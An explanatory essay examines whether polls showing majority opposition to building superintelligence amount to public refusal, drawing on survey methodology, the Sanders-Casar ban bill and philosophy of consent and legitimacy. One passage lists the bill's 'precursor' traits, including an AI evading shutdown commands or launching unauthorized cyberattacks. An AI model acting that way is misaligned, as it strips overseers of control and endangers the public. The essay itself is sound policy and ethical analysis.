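# Public opinion polls as evidence of consent or refusal on superintelligence

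## What the polls found and what is claimed from them

Pollsters have asked the public whether anyone should build superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and if so on what conditions. Companies including OpenAI and Meta have said they intend to build it. The best-known polls come from the United States, with a few from Canada and Europe, and most date from 2025 and 2026. Far more Americans think AI is developing too fast than too slowly. In several surveys about superintelligence itself, majorities want nobody to build it yet, or ever.

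Campaigners for a ban conclude from these polls that the public has refused superintelligence, and that companies that continue developing it do so without public consent. Critics think a few minutes of answers to a questionnaire are too little evidence for that conclusion. The disagreement is partly about survey method and partly about consent and legitimacy. Even if a poll measured opinion perfectly, campaigners would still have to explain why an opinion counts as a refusal.

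### How pollsters define superintelligence

Pollsters cannot assume that respondents know the word "superintelligence", so they describe it. The fullest description comes from a poll that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of advanced AI, commissioned from the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette in autumn 2025. According to the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that "superhuman AI" means systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description gave six examples, including scientific discoveries far beyond human researchers, strategic planning that outmaneuvers human organizations, and AI systems that design better AI systems. Respondents also read that many researchers expect AI to advance rapidly, perhaps within months or weeks,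 from "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts, to superhuman AI. The description ended with the enormous benefits that proponents foresee and the extreme risks that critics foresee.

Other descriptions are shorter. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Bryson Gillette, polling registered voters a year later, defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. FLI's campaign material uses a slightly lower bar, AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. All three definitions concern what a system can do, so respondents have to judge for themselves whether it would obey anyone.

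### How a poll works

Pollsters estimate what a large population thinks, such as all adults in the United States, by interviewing a sample of usually one or two thousand people. Some polls cover only registered voters, or "likely voters" whom the pollster expects to turn out. No sample mirrors the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers, counting those from underrepresented groups more and others less, until the sample matches the population's mix of age, sex, race and education. Many also adjust for past votes. AP-NORC (2026), the joint polling center of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, weights its sample using a government population survey and the 2024 presidential result.

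The margin of error is how far a poll result may differ from the true figure by chance. For a share near 50% in a simple random sample of *n* people, it is about 0.98/√*n*, and 95 out of 100 such samples would fall within that distance of the true figure. That gives 2.2 points for 2,000 people and 3.1 for 1,000. Weighting widens the margin because some answers then count for more than others. Pollsters measure this with the "design effect", the factor by which the variance grows. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 adults, which raises the margin from 2.7 points to about 3.5. Bryson Gillette states a margin of 2.2 points for its 2,000 interviews, which is the figure for a simple random sample, so the real uncertainty is probably closer to the 2.9 points that AP-NORC reports for a slightly larger sample. The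 margin covers only chance error, and even a perfect sample would not remove the bias from a leading question.

Pollsters mainly use two kinds of panel. For a probability panel, they draw households at random, recruit people in them, and interview those people repeatedly over time, as NORC does with its AmeriSpeak panel. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who signed up to answer surveys. YouGov (2026) selects a group of such volunteers that resembles the population. Weighting can correct only for traits the pollster has data on, while random selection also protects against differences nobody thought to measure. In an online survey about AI, weighting may fail to correct for differences in how comfortable people are with technology.

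### The main results

Campaigners and journalists most often cite five surveys. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its own account of the first, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The progressive firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, and the left-leaning news site Common Dreams reported the answers. Politico had the London firm Public First poll six countries. The conservative outlet The Blaze covered the American results in *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), and the Romanian news site Digi24 covered all six countries. AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI, and Labow (2026) reported the results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a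 think tank concerned with technological rivalry between states, and Vigers and Lall presented the findings in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*.

The table lists these polls alongside related surveys, including Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and one by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania. It runs from questions about worry to questions about a ban.

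| What the question measures | Sponsor and pollster | Sample and dates | Gist of the question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | Politico, Public First | 2,064 US adults, 13–15 Sept 2026 | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least "moderate" | The Blaze |
| Pace | AP-NORC | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 Sept 2026 | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly | Labow |
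| Pace | Pew | US adults, 17–23 Feb 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure | Pew Research Center |
| Regulation | Gallup, SCSP | US adults, 2025 | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first? | 80% rules, 9% speed | Vigers and Lall |
| Regulation | Annenberg | 1,330 US citizens, 17 Feb–20 Mar 2026 | Has government done too little to regulate AI? | 65% too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
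| Pause | Politico, Public First | Adults in six countries, Sept 2026 | Pause AI to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits? | US 48% to 31%; for a pause, 45% in Germany to 51% in the UK | Digi24, The Blaze |
| Conditional prohibition | FLI, Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 64% not yet or never | Bryson Gillette |
| Opposition, no term stated | Bryson Gillette | 1,000 US registered voters, late Sept 2026 | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed | Mousicos |
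| Permanent prohibition, with a pause | Data for Progress | Over 1,300 US likely voters, published 9 Sept 2026 | Support or oppose the Sanders-Casar proposal? | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |

Questions about worry ask people how dangerous they think AI is, which is different from asking whether they want something done about it. In Politico's American sample, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. More than half of adults in each of the six countries put the risk at moderate or higher. Only 48% of the American sample chose a pause, so at least 15% saw a moderate or higher risk and did not choose one.

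Pew and AP-NORC polls taken seven months apart found nearly the same share of people saying AI development is moving too fast, 63% and 64%. YouGov (2026) found 71% in a poll of 9–11 May. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a lower figure for September, half of voters. The comparable figure for 2023 was 49%, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, though a different survey team asked that question. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the pace was too fast.

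The answer "too quickly" does not specify how much slower people want AI development to go. For CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Respondents preferred slowing AI down to stopping it completely, which very few wanted. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A person can consistently want both, but the US government could satisfy both wishes only if China slowed down too.

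Support for regulation is broader still, and it is the easiest result to overinterpret. Gallup's respondents chose safety rules over speed by 80% to 9%, and 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, though Gallup did not ask which rules they had in mind. In the same survey, 79% called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a similar split from a Fox News poll of registered voters, in which eight in ten favored careful development and two in ten favored speed to stay ahead of countries like China. People who ask for regulation usually expect the regulated activity to continue, so these majorities are weak evidence of opposition to AI development itself.

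A conditional prohibition is a ban that lapses when developers meet a stated test, such as proof of safety. The advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) found that 76% of adults favored making companies prove their systems safe before release and 12% opposed it, but that is a condition on selling a product, while FLI asked about development itself. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides the 64% into 30% who thought superhuman AI should never be developed and 34% who would allow it after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. (Transformer, a publication on AI, discloses that FLI donates to its publisher.) Another 16% gave answers that Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous, and 16% were content with normal business development or with development as fast as possible. For expert-level AI, the share against development,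 now or ever, was not much lower, at 57%.

The 64% in FLI's poll agree only that superintelligence should not be developed now. If scientists confirmed a safe method, the condition set by 34% would be met, and only the other 30% would still be opposed. The poll therefore supports a ban that ends once a safe method is confirmed, and gives much less support to a permanent one. Politico's poll asked respondents to choose between pausing to reduce risks and continuing for further benefits, without specifying what would end the pause.

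The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar announced on 3 September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, the ban would cover both development and deployment, and advanced AI development would pause until a new federal regulator had working rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

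The bill covers more than the pollsters' definitions of superintelligence do. According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), a Hong Kong report on the draft, superintelligence includes any system able to overthrow the US government, and the ban extends to "precursor" traits such as evading shutdown commands, launching unauthorized cyberattacks or helping to design biological weapons. A model could show one of these traits while being worse than people at many other things. The temporary pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September and that it is in committee in both chambers, as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. After Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a co-sponsor, urged her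 party to take up a pause on the first day of the new session.

Data for Progress published its result two weeks before that introduction, so its respondents judged an outline of the proposal. Support reached 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. One answer covered both the temporary pause and the permanent ban, so the 68% may include people who wanted only the pause. An older survey, which YouGov carried out for the AI Policy Institute, comes closer to measuring support for a ban alone. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63% of 1,118 voters wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence from ever being achieved. That is about twice the "never" share in FLI's poll, which also offered a conditional option.

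In a contrasting survey published by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of respondents disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its potential benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. These statements concern AI in general, so a person could reject them and still oppose superintelligence. But the results are evidence against reading the polls as a rejection of all AI.

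Every question in the table that names superintelligence or superhuman AI comes from an advocacy group, a progressive polling firm or a public affairs company. The news organizations and research centers asked about AI in general. This matters even if every poll was conducted honestly, because the sponsor decides what to ask and which result leads the press release.

Outside the United States the evidence is thinner. In Politico's poll of six countries (the US, Canada, the UK, France, Spain and Germany), between 30% and 40% of adults wanted development to continue. About half supported a pause, which Digi24 described as a majority, though no country went above 51%. In Canada and the UK, 53% accepted falling behind other countries for the sake of safety. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* summarizes a survey of nine European countries as a demand for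 rules rather than bans. Surveys covering more countries have asked about AI in daily life. Pew polled 25 countries in spring 2025, and Tangermann, a journalist at the magazine Futurism, reported that a significant share of people were more concerned than excited about AI's growing presence in daily life. In autumn 2025, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults for Google in 21 countries, including India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Brazil. Unease about AI in daily life is weak evidence of people's views on superintelligence, and the polls that campaigners cite on superintelligence are American.

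### What campaigners claim

FLI released its poll in October 2025 together with the Statement on Superintelligence. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the signatories want a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Obama. Under the second condition, even a system that scientists agreed was safe would remain prohibited until the public accepted it. The one-sentence statement does not specify who would measure buy-in or how much of it would count as strong.

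Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible", so it includes the about 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, the 16% whom Bryson Gillette called ambiguous, and the undecided. Tegmark's statement is accurate if "race" means developing at top speed, but the share who opposed building the technology now was 64%.

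Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, said that no developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK", that FLI had asked, and that people found it unacceptable. FLI's poll surveyed 2,000 adults, all in the United States. In its summary of the poll, FLI finds a "clear mandate" for policymakers and industry to advance cautiously. The release accompanying the statement describes companies as proceeding without "broad public consent".

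Sanders makes the case on democratic grounds. "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future," he said when he announced the bill. Later that month, at a Washington forum with Bannon, he complained that the public had had "virtually no input" into the AI revolution, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Digital Today's *Sanders says 97 percent of Americans want AI regulation* reports that he cited Gallup's 97% figure as a reason for Congress to act on voters' views instead of the companies'.

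The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) goes further, telling lawmakers in a memo that voters in both parties overwhelmingly oppose AI's "development and deployment". The first result it cites is the same 97%, but those respondents wanted rules for AI, and 79% of people in that survey also wanted American AI to be ahead.

The argument has four steps: majorities oppose building superintelligence now; their opposition amounts to a refusal; builders need the public's permission because superintelligence would endanger everyone; and companies that continue therefore act illegitimately. Few campaigners state all four steps. Polls provide direct evidence only on the first, which is where critics have focused.

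Critics say that answers depend on how the question is worded. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, likely voters preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. Critics also doubt that people care enough for their answers to bind anyone, since Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI likely, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. Others suspect that opinion follows the headlines, as Public First interviewed its American respondents in the same week that warnings from current and former Anthropic employees filled the news. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, argued that fear of AI is outpacing experience with it, noting that at least a third of respondents in every country Politico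 polled except Spain had rarely or never used AI.

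## Consent, refusal and the difference between an opinion and an act

Whether majority opposition to superintelligence amounts to a public refusal depends on what counts as refusing. Refusing, like consenting, is something a person does. A patient refuses an operation by telling the surgeon not to perform it. If she dreads the operation and says nothing, she has an opinion about it but has not refused it.

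### What counts as consent

Consent is always to something in particular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to what someone else does to them "under a certain description". A patient who agrees to have her appendix removed has not agreed to have a kidney removed. Within those limits, consent makes permissible what would otherwise be an assault.

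Consent is valid only if the person is competent (able to understand and weigh the decision), chooses voluntarily and has adequate information. The political philosopher A. John Simmons (1998) adds in *Forms and conditions* that what the person consents to must be acceptable. Most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, for example. Someone who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone could argue that permission to build it is void for the same reason, in which case no majority could validly give it.

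Philosophers disagree about whether a person must also communicate her consent. Tom Dougherty thinks she must, just as she must communicate a promise to make one. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, agree with him about promises but hold that consent is simply an attitude, which can exist even if no one hears of it.

If Alexander and colleagues are right, pollsters can in principle discover refusals by asking about attitudes. Campaigners would still have to show that respondents have the relevant attitude, since a person can think a technology reckless without ever having considered whether anyone needs her permission to build it. If Dougherty is right, a person has not refused until she communicates with the people whose conduct is at issue, and a poll measures at most how many people would refuse if given the chance.

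According to the summary *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, Simmons thinks that earlier political philosophers failed to separate consent as an attitude from consent as an occurrence. A citizen who approves of her government consents to it in attitude, but she consents in the sense that creates obligations only if she has done something that counts as consenting.

### What a respondent does when she answers

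Some respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll answered that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. They were adults, whom doctors and judges presume to be competent. They answered voluntarily, since they could have abandoned the survey. They had read only a short description of the technology, but people who consent to medical research often understand little more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many research participants do not grasp that they might not receive the treatment under study in a placebo-controlled trial.

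Her answer was also very general, covering superhuman AI built by anyone, by any method and at any time, whereas a patient responds to one surgeon's proposal. That generality would be a serious defect in a yes, but it matters less in a no, because a person can sensibly refuse a whole class of things, as people who refuse all blood transfusions do.

The respondent did not knowingly consent or refuse when she answered the poll. The philosopher David Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, writes that "you can't consent without realizing it", and the same seems true of refusing. Nobody told her that her answer would permit or forbid anything. She gave it to a polling firm, which combined it with 1,999 others and published percentages.

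Doctors in England work with a similar distinction. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an adult with capacity can make an "advance decision" to refuse a specified treatment if she later loses the capacity to consent. NHS England's *Advance decisions to refuse treatment* (2017) explains that a valid and applicable advance decision legally binds everyone involved in the patient's care. It contrasts this with an advance statement, which sets out a person's wishes, preferences, beliefs and values. Doctors take the statement into account when they decide what is best for the patient, but it does not bind them. A survey answer is much closer to an advance statement than to an advance decision.

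A pollster could bring a survey closer to a decision by telling respondents that named companies were asking for their permission and would receive each answer as a yes or a no. The polls that campaigners cite instead ask what people think should happen. Even the redesigned survey would record the decisions of only a couple of thousand people, and whether a majority can refuse on behalf of everyone else is a question about democratic legitimacy.

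### The asymmetry between refusal and absence of consent

A critic of development can give up the claim that the public has refused and still have an argument. It runs as follows:

1. Building superintelligence would expose people to a serious risk of death or other grave harm.
2. Exposing a person to such a risk wrongs her unless she has permitted it.
3. A person has permitted something only if she has given permission. Silence, ignorance and indifference do not amount to giving it.
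4. Most people have given no permission for superintelligence.
5. So building it would wrong them, whether or not any of them has refused.

The argument works because consent and its absence have different default effects. In the theories of political authority that Estlund describes, consent creates authority only if it meets certain standards, while non-consent prevents authority "without the need to meet any standards at all". Estlund goes on to criticize this asymmetry. Yale University's policy on sex, which Dougherty treats as representative in *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence*, similarly forbids inferring consent from the absence of a "no". In medicine, Lord Donaldson wrote for the English Court of Appeal in *Re T* (1992) that, outside emergencies, absence of consent has "much the same effect as a refusal".

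This argument hardly depends on polls. A campaigner who relies on it need not worry if next year's surveys show less opposition, because holding an opinion, favorable or unfavorable, is not an act of permission or refusal. For the same reason, companies could not claim consent if the polls turned in their favor. The Future of Life Institute's complaint that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent" is therefore easier to defend than its director's claim that people were asked and found the project unacceptable.

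The second premise is the easiest to attack, because governments routinely impose risks without asking each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of changes to traffic regulations, which can affect accident rates on a large scale but which nobody thinks require every citizen's consent. If they did, one person could block any road. Requiring everyone's permission would also forbid superintelligence however safe it became, which is more than most campaigners ask for.

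Campaigners can reply that superintelligence differs from a traffic rule. In the encyclopedia's account, full consent matters more when an intervention is riskier, has more impact or is more controversial, and when the practitioner has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. A company that expects to profit from superintelligence resembles a surgeon with a financial stake in the operation. Traffic officials also act under laws that elected legislators passed, while the developers chose their goal themselves. Campaigners who make this reply change the premise, because they accept that a legislature could give permission for people who would individually have refused. Building superintelligence without either kind of permission would still be wrong.

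### Three patients

Medical cases show how far the asymmetry between consent and refusal holds. Suppose a competent adult refuses a safe operation that would prevent a moderate disability because he has misunderstood the medical facts, and there is no time to correct him. Consent based on the same misunderstanding would be invalid, but doctors still may not operate on him by force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a "No" to bodily intervention is often a "No" even from a patient who lacks the information to authorize a "Yes". Some philosophers would allow forced care in similar cases, arguing that the patient's refusal does not express what he rationally wants.

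Judges have also allowed treatment despite an uninformed refusal. Miss T, a young woman 34 weeks pregnant, developed pneumonia after a road accident. She twice told hospital staff that she did not want a blood transfusion, each time shortly after being alone with her mother, a fervent Jehovah's Witness. She asked about alternatives, such as sugar solutions. A doctor said that these could be used but were less effective, and that transfusions were not often necessary after a Caesarean. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her. When she was unconscious and critically ill, a judge allowed the transfusion, and the English Court of Appeal upheld his decision.

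Lord Donaldson's reasoning in that case is useful for interpreting polls. He held that a refusal stands whether the patient's reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent", but only within its true scope, and that it lapses if it rests on a false assumption. His example was a patient who refuses blood so long as there is an effective alternative. The 34% in the Future of Life Institute's poll whose opposition was conditional gave a similar answer. If a respondent said no only because she believed that superhuman AI would follow expert-level AI within weeks, and that belief is false, her opposition loses its force.

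An invalid refusal does not amount to consent, however. Miss T's doctors could proceed only because she had, in effect, made no decision and could no longer make one. Lord Donaldson added that doctors should consult any patient who can still be consulted. So a defender of superintelligence development who shows that poll respondents were misinformed has a good reason to inform them and ask again, but does not have their permission to proceed in the meantime.

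Doctors may save the life of an unconscious patient who has never said anything about treatment, so absence of consent does not always block an act. In the Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), Justice Robins quoted three requirements for this exception. First, the patient must be unable to decide, and nobody legally authorized to decide for her can be available. Second, delay must threaten serious injury or death. Third, it must be the case that a reasonable person would consent in the circumstances and that the patient probably would too.

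The emergency exception to medical consent does not apply to superintelligence, because the public can be asked, and so can governments that could decide for it. Someone who wants superintelligence quickly, to cure diseases or to stay ahead of a rival state, can claim that delay is dangerous, but that is only one of the exception's requirements. Another is that people would probably consent, and a developer cannot assume this when most people in a survey say "not yet" or "never".

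The *Malette* case also shows what a refusal adds to an absence of consent. Georgette Malette was unconscious and bleeding heavily after a car crash in 1979 when a nurse found a signed card in her purse, which stated that as a Jehovah's Witness she wanted no blood under any circumstances. Dr. David Shulman gave her transfusions anyway. The trial judge accepted that he may well have saved her life, but Shulman still had to pay her $20,000 for battery. The Ontario Court of Appeal held that if there had been no card, he would have been free to treat her without her consent. This gives campaigners a reason to want a public refusal as well as an absence of consent.

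Dr. Shulman's doubts about the card resemble critics' doubts about polls. He did not know whether Malette still held those beliefs, whether her family had pressed her to sign, or whether she had understood the risks. The court dismissed these doubts as speculation because no evidence supported them, and it found her instructions "clear, precise and unequivocal". A poll answer is weaker because it does not instruct anyone, and because researchers have gathered evidence that such answers vary with wording and change over time.

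The remaining patient once told a friend, "I would never want that." Nancy Cruzan's case was similar. Infoplease's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* recounts that, before the accident that left her with no chance of recovery, she had remarked that she would not want to live as a "vegetable". Her parents asked the hospital to disconnect her feeding tubes. Missouri's highest court found her statements to a housemate unreliable evidence of her intent, and in 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution allowed the state to require "clear and convincing evidence" of her wishes.

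What a patient told her friends is evidence of her attitude, and doctors should weigh it even where it does not bind them. Survey answers have the same standing. They are better evidence in one respect than Nancy Cruzan's remark to her housemate, because a pollster records the answers of a large sample as they are given, while the housemate had to remember one conversation. That makes survey answers more precise, but they are still evidence of attitudes rather than decisions.

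Missouri resolved doubts about Cruzan's wishes in favor of keeping her alive, and Lord Donaldson likewise thought that doubtful refusals should give way to the preservation of life. With superintelligence, the danger to life comes from building it, so the same policy would put the burden of doubt on those who want to go ahead and would weigh against building it on doubtful permission. Someone defending that course would have to show that waiting would lose more lives than building would put at risk.

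### Whether silence or use can count as consent

Defenders of development can also claim that people have already consented by their behavior. More than a billion people reportedly use ChatGPT every week, most of them voluntarily, and their use helps pay for further research. This is an argument from tacit consent, which a person gives by silence or conduct instead of words.

Tacit consent is sometimes real. Ward's *Consent and Voting* repeats an example from Simmons in which the chair of a meeting asks whether anyone objects to moving next week's meeting from Thursday to Tuesday. Nobody speaks, and their silence binds them as firmly as a spoken yes.

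John Locke used the idea of tacit consent to explain why people have a duty to obey governments they never expressly agreed to. In his *Second Treatise of Government*, he argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory, even by traveling on its highways, tacitly consents to obey its laws. According to a chapter on Locke from Essential Scholars (2022), the danger in such arguments is that people will treat a lack of express consent as evidence of tacit consent. Another objection, in course notes from Pomona College, is that few people think they are expressing anything by using the roads, and that someone who wanted to withhold consent would have no reasonable way to do it.

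In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume attacked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who does not consent to the captain's rule by staying when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

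Simmons turned such objections into a list of conditions in his paper "Tacit Consent and Political Obligation". An article from IAPSS, an association of political science students, quotes some of them. The table applies them to the chair's question and to the use of ChatGPT.

| Simmons's condition for tacit consent | Silence at the meeting | Using ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Consent is clearly called for, and the person knows it | Met: the chair asks for objections | Not met: users accept terms for a product, and nobody asks them about superintelligence |
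| There is a reasonable period for objections, and the person knows how to object | Met: anyone can speak up | Not met: there is no such period |
| The person knows when that period ends | Met: the chair moves on | Not met: there is no deadline |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Met: a few words are enough | Doubtful: people can stop using it, but that does not tell anyone why |
| Objecting does not cost the person dearly | Met | Mostly met, though less so for people who need it at work |

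Most people could give up ChatGPT far more easily than Hume's peasant could emigrate, so the comparison is imperfect. But using ChatGPT is still not consent to superintelligence, because users have no reason to think that asking a chatbot for a recipe counts as agreeing to it. They have consented, at most, to the service they are using. And a billion users would be about one person in eight worldwide, so even if all of them had consented, most of humanity would not have.

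Using AI does tell us something about a person's attitudes. Simmons distinguishes giving a sign of consent from conduct that merely "implies" it. The latter includes acts that are not acts of consenting at all, according to *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day presumably finds it useful, and a pollster who reports hostility to AI in general should take that into account. But the same person can still oppose a system that would outperform every human.

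Some philosophers defend looser accounts of tacit consent. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, defines it as an absence of active dissent, and Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke's version as a reasonable presumption that evidence can rebut. Both write about states. If a defender of superintelligence development borrowed their accounts, polls would matter more, because they could help rebut the presumption. Signing the Statement on Superintelligence would count for even more, since a signatory dissents publicly and knowingly.

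### Consent that people would give, or ought to give

A defender of development may concede that the public has not consented but argue that it would if people understood what was being offered. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. Doctors reason this way about unconscious patients, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of "presumed consent". Doctors might presume that the patient has actually agreed, which is often plainly false, or that she would agree if she could, because most people would and nothing suggests that she is an exception.

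On the available evidence, most people would not agree now. Developers could answer that respondents would change their minds if they knew more about the expected benefits. They may be right, and surveys taken after a balanced briefing can test this, but predicting people's answer is no substitute for asking them. In *Re T*, Lord Donaldson told doctors that they may not set aside a refusal by concluding that the patient would have reversed it in the new situation, because this would "simply deny" the patient's right of decision. They may consider only whether the patient meant the refusal to apply in that situation.

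A more basic objection is that consent nobody gave is not consent. Edmundson (2011) observes that tacit and hypothetical consent have seemed untrue to the core idea of willing consent. Estlund replies that ordinary consent theory also relies on fictions, because when someone consents under duress, we treat her as if she had not.

Estlund's proposal, normative consent, makes a person's actual refusal irrelevant in some cases. In his example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, that she needs him to do as she says. Joe would be wrong to refuse, but if authority always required consent, refusing would still free him from her authority. Estlund finds it implausible that being "despicable" should free Joe from a duty. Estlund concludes that some wrongful refusals are void, so Joe has a duty to obey just as if he had agreed, even when her orders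 are somewhat mistaken.

A defender of development could say the same about superintelligence. If it would cure diseases and relieve poverty on a vast scale, perhaps people would be wrong to withhold permission, and their refusals would be void. It might not even matter that nobody asked them. Estlund considers the objection that a person cannot wrongly refuse what nobody offered her, and replies that the offer would have made no moral difference if she would have been under the authority whether she accepted or refused.

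Estlund limits the idea in a way that blocks most of this argument. A person whose refusal of authority is void has a duty to obey, but the void refusal does not permit anyone to do anything to her. If I wrongly refuse to lend you my car for a trip to the movies, you still may not take it, and if someone wrongly refuses sex, it is still wrong to have sex with them. Estlund admits he has no exact criterion for which refusals are void, but he notes that treating the refusals in the sex and car cases as void would let others interfere with a person or her property. Imposing a risk of death is much more like those cases than like Joe's.

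Others have nevertheless extended normative consent beyond authority. Saunders uses it to defend taking organs from the dead without their actual consent, arguing that it would be wrong to withhold consent. Manson points out that this is radical because it rejects the usual assumption that using the organs without consent is prohibited. Even if Saunders is right, his argument concerns dead donors, who run no risk, whereas superintelligence might harm living people.

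The defender must also show that refusing would be wrong, and large benefits do not establish that. Estlund imagines a temple to the true god, which might have enormous value, though nobody would have a duty to help build it. People do have a duty to save someone from drowning if they can. Curing diseases may look more like the rescue, but the swimmer's need would not justify risking the lives of everyone on the beach. People who decline such a gamble, or ask for proof of safety first, do not seem to be doing anything wrong.

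Finally, normative consent may add nothing to the argument. If the benefits are great enough to make refusal wrong, a defender can appeal to them directly and leave consent out. Estlund resists this objection in the case of authority, because whether a person ought to accept a new authority is a different question from whether she is already under one. The two questions are harder to separate with risk, because whatever would make it wrong for people to object to a risk would usually also make it right to impose the risk without their consent.

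## When public opinion bears on democratic legitimacy

A legislature may permit something that many affected people would refuse. Parliaments approve airports over the objections of people who will live under the flight path, and most of us think the objectors lost fairly. Campaigners who appeal to democracy to oppose superintelligence therefore need an argument about the public as a whole.

A public gives permission through authorization, which is permission by a procedure entitled to decide for everyone, such as a vote or a law. A decision has democratic legitimacy when the people who made it had the right to make it for the public, either because of how they made it or because they are accountable to the public for it.

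### The argument in five steps

Put in terms of authorization, the campaigners' argument has five steps:

1. Building superintelligence imposes a grave, irreversible risk on everyone.
2. Nobody may impose such a risk on a public without its authorization.
3. Authorization is lacking where a stable, informed majority objects.
4. Polls show such a majority.
5. So continued development lacks democratic legitimacy.

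The conclusion follows if the four premises are true. Premise 3 describes only one way authorization can be missing. It can also be missing where nobody has an opinion, so the argument from absence of consent does not depend on polls.

The closest scholarly statement of premise 2, Lazar and Pascal's *AGI and Democracy* (2024), predates the polls. Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should let companies pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. They define AGI as a system that matches or beats the median human at any cognitive task, a lower bar than superintelligence. They think the public debate has covered only guardrails, the rules that limit a technology's harms. They argue that a technology that will change everyone's life also needs a "democratic greenlight", a decision by the public that it wants the technology built. They call it "self-evidently undemocratic" to leave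 that choice to a few companies.

Truthdig's opinion article *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* adds survey evidence to this reasoning and calls the companies' conduct a form of tyranny. It cites a Glassdoor survey in which the share of American employees with a favorable view of AI fell from 81% in 2019 to 43%, and a Pew survey in which half of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The article concludes that the public would probably end the whole enterprise if it could vote. That does not follow from surveys about AI at work and at home, and when YouGov asked Americans in September 2026, very few wanted to stop AI completely.

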